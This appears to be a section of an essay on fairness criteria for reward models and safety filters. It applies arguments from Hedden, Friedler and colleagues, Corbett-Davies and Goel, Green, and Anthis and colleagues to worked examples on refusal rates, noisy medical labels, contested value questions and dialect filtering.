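The covariance formula also applies to refusals, stereotypes and anything else a developer can count. Under this formula, a reward that treats two groups identically can widen the gap between them. If the reference model refuses 10% of requests from one group and 20% from another, and the reward for refusing is 0.20 higher than for complying in both groups, training at β = 0.1 raises the refusal rates to 45% and 65%, which doubles the gap from 10 percentage points to 20. A developer should therefore measure each group's error rates on the policy's responses, using the finished system's β or N, and compare them with the reference model's.

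Annotators from each group should also judge the policy's responses, because the developer can't tell from a calibrated reward how often the policy satisfies each group. On prompts that divide people, the developer can compare how often the policy takes each side with the share of annotators who prefer that side. The KL divergence is worth measuring separately for each group, since the overall figure can hide a large change for a small group.

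Selection changes base rates, so they need to be measured again too. In the first example with scores of 0.8 and 0.3, 60% of group a's responses and 40% of group b's were acceptable. Suppose every prompt in a group has the same mix of candidates and the scores are calibrated on each prompt. Best-of-4 sampling then raises the base rates to 79% and 60%, and best-of-16 sampling raises them to 80% and 79%. With base rates that close, calibration and balance hardly conflict, but only because nearly every response that users receive has the same score.

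## Arguments about which criterion should give way

The theorems show that calibration and balance conflict, but a designer also needs a reason to prefer one. Some writers defend calibration, and some say the choice depends on how well the labels measure what matters. Others would change the decision or narrow the question instead of picking a criterion. Most of them had courts, banks or colleges in mind, so applying their arguments to rewards takes extra steps.

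### Coins in two rooms

In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden rules out criteria by reasoning that if a perfectly fair prediction can violate a criterion, fairness doesn't require it.

In Hedden's example, each person draws a coin at random, and the coin's label gives its exact chance of landing heads. A lottery then sends each person to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method uses the label as the score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. This method ignores the rooms, and no other method could do better.

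| | Score | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0.75 | 9 | 3 |
| Room A | 0.125 | 1 | 7 |
| Room B | 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| Room B | 0.4 | 4 | 6 |

Both rooms have a base rate of 50% and calibrated scores. But people whose coins land heads have an average score of 0.69 in room A and 0.52 in room B, so the scores violate balance. The false positive rate is 30% in room A and 40% in room B, the false negative rates are 10% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden lists, the argument rules out all but calibration within groups. Hedden adds that violating one of the others may still be evidence of unfairness but isn't unfair in itself.

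The formula for randomly ordered comparisons, 1/2 + 2Var(S), applies here too and gives exactly Hedden's averages. The example therefore supports treating imbalance between user groups as only a warning sign.

One reply is that a coin's label describes that coin alone, while predictions about people come from data on other, similar people. Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, conclude that group criteria may still be relevant to most decisions based on predictions. Hertweck's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds that they might be necessary for some widely used systems. The reply applies to reward models because a reward model's 60% may only reflect a shortage of data from the group concerned, whereas a coin's 60% is a fact about the coin.

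In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen questions calibration, the one criterion that Hedden keeps. People don't consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, so it's hard to see why they should do so for an algorithm.

Another difficulty is that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 400 responses have a score of 0.7, with 100 in each row of this invented example:

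| | Acceptable |
|---|---|
| Medical question, dialect | 50 |
| Medical question, mainstream English | 90 |
| Other question, dialect | 90 |
| Other question, mainstream English | 50 |

The score is calibrated separately for dialect, mainstream English, medical questions and other questions. Yet a dialect speaker with a medical question has only a 50% chance of an acceptable answer. Calibration within every possible group would require perfect prediction, because one of those groups consists of exactly the acceptable responses. A designer who accepts Hedden's argument still has to decide which groups the score must be calibrated for.

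Hedden also considers coins without labels. If every coin in room A has a 10% chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30% chance, only a score that uses the room can be calibrated. Hedden would be inclined to give up blindness to groups rather than calibration. When annotator groups disagree about the same response, giving up blindness means telling the reward model which group the annotator belongs to.

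### Real differences and biased measurement

Hedden takes the outcome of each coin flip as given, but a designer often has only an imperfect record of outcomes. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that the right method depends on what one believes about measurement. They distinguish the construct space, which contains the qualities one would ideally base a decision on, from the observed space, which contains the measurements. A college may care about applicants' grit, for example, but see only their survey answers.

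They set out two beliefs:

- "What you see is what you get": measured differences between people closely match the real ones. Formally, the distance between any two people changes by at most a small ε from one space to the other.
- "We're all equal": the groups have nearly the same distribution of the real quality, so any large gap between their measurements comes from the measuring.

Under the first belief, a designer can treat people fairly by giving similar decisions to people with similar measurements. Under the second, the designer can avoid discrimination by equalising outcomes across groups. Each method can go wrong if the other belief is true. Equalising outcomes disadvantages the better-qualified group if the groups really differ, and treating people with similar measurements alike passes on any bias in the measurements.

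Ordinary noise is compatible with the first belief. Friedler and colleagues reserve the term structural bias for errors that affect groups differently. They measure it by dividing the distortion of distances between groups by the distortion of distances within groups. They note that structural bias can exist alongside real differences between groups. They also note that one can adopt "we're all equal" as a policy without believing it. A college might adopt it because applicants didn't choose their schools.

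These beliefs also affect whether the calibration theorem applies. If two groups have the same true base rate and differ only in their recorded labels, calibration and balance conflict for the recorded labels, but the theorem doesn't prevent a score from satisfying both for the true labels.

*The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticises the model, in which nobody can know the construct space. This is a serious problem for qualities like grit, but less so for many rewards, because a developer can often pay for a better measurement, such as a doctor's check of a medical answer.

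### The cost of equal error rates

Equalising error rates can harm the people it is supposed to protect. In *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) consider a court that detains defendants to prevent violent crime. If a detention does a fraction c as much harm as a violent crime, the court does best by detaining everyone whose risk is at least c, regardless of race. They prove that if the court must equalise either false positive rates or detention rates, the best rule instead uses a separate threshold for each group.

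Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, work this out for Broward County with c at 25%. Equal false positive rates would require a threshold of 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The paper prints these figures the other way round, which contradicts its explanation.) The court would then detain some white defendants whose risk doesn't justify detention and release some Black defendants whose risk does justify it. If most violence happens within communities, the releases would harm Black communities, so both groups would be worse off. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (2022) likewise argues that enforcing a fairness metric can harm the people it should protect.

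The false positive rate is also a poor measure of how well a system serves a group. Corbett-Davies and Goel lowered the rate for Black defendants to the rate for white defendants by blurring the Black defendants' scores. This reduced the area under the curve from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than chance. The rate also falls if the police arrest more low-risk people whom the court then releases. The same problem arises with a safety filter. Suppose it blocks 20 of 100 harmless messages in a dialect. If the developer also runs it on 100 greetings in that dialect and it blocks none, the rate drops from 20% to 10%, but it still blocks the same 20 messages.

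Calibration also offers only weak protection. A bank could score applicants by neighbourhood alone, ignoring income and credit history. If Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated, but creditworthy people in poor areas get no loans. A filter that recognised little about a message except its dialect could be calibrated in the same way.

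Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using group membership where it helps, and then applying one threshold to everyone. In Broward County, for example, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended less than 50% of the time and men with the same score more than 60%. The case for one threshold depends on mistakes being equally harmful for everyone. Where they aren't, Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different thresholds may be justified.

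### Changing the decision or narrowing the question

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, objects that these arguments concern only a single moment of decision. Even with a perfect risk score, which is both calibrated and balanced, courts would jail Black defendants more often if past discrimination had left them at higher risk. Green argues that the dilemma is troubling when members of a disadvantaged group are more likely to have a trait and the decision punishes people for it. Reformers could change the first condition by improving access to education and housing, which would reduce the difference in risk, or the second by offering high-risk defendants support instead of jail. Reoffending did not increase in several jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies.

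A developer can change base rates more easily than a court can, because the responses come from the developer's own policy. In the example with base rates of 50% and 35%, the average imbalance was about 10 points. If the developer improved the policy until 45% of group b's responses were acceptable, an equally informative score would have an average imbalance of 3.5 points. This does not fully escape the theorem, which still applies to the new scores, but it makes the conflict much smaller. Green also sees a role for formal criteria in cases where neither condition holds.

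Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, doubt that a general-purpose language model can satisfy even one group criterion across all its uses. A criterion applies to a particular population, task and set of sensitive traits, and language models serve a vast number of combinations. Calibrating a score for every combination of 20 tasks, 10 countries and five traits with four groups each would involve 20 × 10 × 4⁵, or 204,800 groups, and 100 labelled responses for each would come to over 20 million. Calibrating for each task, country and trait group separately would involve only 50 groups, but the score may then be biased where they overlap.

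Tasks also differ in what they require. A lender may want to exclude gender, but a model that answers medical questions may need to know it. Anthis and colleagues add that fair components don't guarantee a fair system. The constrained reward that produces a less fair policy is an example.

They concede that they haven't proved their claims mathematically and that researchers still need to measure how far real systems can satisfy the criteria. Their statement that conflicting criteria can't hold together in practice, even approximately, is too strong, because Bell and colleagues found many approximate solutions when base rates differed by up to 10 points. The more convincing conclusion is that a developer should test a model in each setting where people use it, with data from real use and help from the people affected.

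### What each position recommends

None of these authors works through the three cases below, so the recommendations are applications of their arguments.

| | Factual question, noisy labels | Contested value question | Safety filter and dialect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedden | Calibrate to the truth for each user group | Calibrate for each annotator group | Calibrate for each dialect, using dialect as an input if necessary |
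| Friedler and colleagues | Find out whether labelling errors affect groups differently | Decide what the label is supposed to measure | Equalise blocking rates only if one assumes that harm is equally common |
| Corbett-Davies and Goel | Use the most accurate estimate and less error-prone labels | No answer until people agree on costs | Use one threshold if mistakes cost everyone the same |
| Green | Improve the answers for badly served groups; otherwise use formal criteria | Make less depend on a single reply | Replace blocking with something milder |
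| Anthis and colleagues | Test each subject and population separately | Ask whose values the reward reflects | Test on real conversations in the dialect |

### A factual question with noisy labels

Suppose annotators judge whether answers to medical questions are correct, and 70% of the answers given to each of two user groups are correct. For group a, annotators mislabel 5% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. Group b uses terms the annotators don't know, so they reject 20% of its correct answers and accept 5% of its wrong ones. The recorded base rates are then 68% for group a and 57.5% for group b.

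A score calibrated to these labels would pass an ordinary audit but be 12.5 points too low for group b on average. It would fail Hedden's criterion, which concerns whether answers are actually correct. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn about the same problem with arrest records, and suggest predicting outcomes that are recorded more reliably, such as arrests for violent offences instead of minor ones. For a reward model, that could mean using questions with checkable answers or asking doctors to relabel a sample. Friedler and colleagues' distinction also suggests that the problem lies in the labels. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) explains that adjusting the scores can correct biased measurement only if the labels are already close to the truth.

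With accurate labels, both base rates are 70%, and the theorem no longer rules out having both calibration and balance. If the errors had affected both groups equally, correcting for them would be simpler. For example, if 10% of correct answers were labelled incorrect and 10% of incorrect answers were labelled correct, an answer with probability p of being correct would be labelled correct with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. A developer who knows the error rate can calculate p from that probability.

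The positions differ if accurate labels still show different base rates, perhaps because group b asks harder questions. Hedden, like Corbett-Davies and Goel, would keep calibration and accept unequal error rates. Green would first ask whether the policy could give group b better answers.

### A contested value question

An expert such as a doctor cannot correct the label when people disagree about values. In the earlier example, 80% of annotators in one country and 30% in another preferred the reply that put a student's wishes above the parents'.

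If the construct is what each annotator prefers, their choices reveal it almost directly. Apart from some noise in their answers, "what you see is what you get" is then true, the 50-point difference is real, and "we're all equal" is false as a claim about these preferences. It could still mean a policy of giving both countries equal weight, which is a political choice. If the construct is instead which reply is truly better, the developer has to decide whether one country's annotators are mistaken, and better measurement can't settle that.

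*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) associates demographic parity with cases where people expect prejudice and have no agreed ground truth. Parity doesn't help with annotator groups, because a group-blind reward satisfies it automatically, even if the developer trained the reward only on one country's annotators.

Hedden's and Corbett-Davies and Goel's arguments both count against predicting 55% for everyone, which is 25 points wrong for each country. But correct predictions of 80% and 30% don't determine which reply to send. A threshold rule requires agreement on how bad each kind of error is, and Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, argue that there is no universally acceptable way to value outcomes. They also point out that adding up everyone's welfare ignores how unequally it is distributed. If the countries are the same size, sending the first reply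 to everyone satisfies 55% of people. Judged by the total, a compromise that satisfied 55% in each country would be equally good, even though the first reply fails 70% of people in the second country.

Green's approach would make the choice matter less, for example with a reply that covers both considerations and leaves the decision to the student. Anthis and colleagues would ask whose values went into the reward, which of their values, and when the developer collected them.

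### A safety filter applied to dialect

Suppose a filter ignores dialect and blocks any message it estimates has at least a 25% chance of being harmful. It gives a score of 30% to a set of messages, three quarters in mainstream English and the rest in a dialect, so it blocks them all. But 35% of the mainstream messages and 15% of the dialect messages are actually harmful, so by the developer's own standard, the filter should block only the mainstream ones.

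Hedden, like Corbett-Davies and Goel, would support letting the score depend on dialect, much as some courts use separate risk scores for women. This repair restores calibration and removes needless blocks for dialect speakers, so in this case people who care most about false positives should want it too.

Calibration won't work if the labels are biased. Annotators who don't know the dialect may mark harmless messages as harmful, and a score calibrated to their labels would reproduce their errors. Friedler and colleagues cite a similar problem with the SAT, a US college entrance exam, where research found that verbal questions worked differently for African American students. A developer should therefore ask dialect speakers to label a sample before estimating each group's base rate. Anthis and colleagues would also insist on real messages, because converting standard text into a dialect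 changes only the style, while real users differ in other ways too.

Suppose the labels are accurate and harmful messages really are more common in one group. Hedden would accept the resulting gap in error rates, as would Corbett-Davies and Goel. Green would reduce the harm each error does. In the refusal example, the model could ask a clarifying question instead of refusing. The gap between the groups would remain, but most users with harmless requests would lose only a little time. People with harmful aims can lie in reply, so clarifying questions suit borderline requests better than plainly dangerous ones.

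Corbett-Davies and Goel's reasoning can also justify a more lenient threshold for dialect speakers. If being blocked harms them 20% more than it harms other users, perhaps because they have fewer other places to get help, their threshold should rise from 25% to 30%. A developer would need evidence of that extra harm, which a difference in false positive rates doesn't provide.
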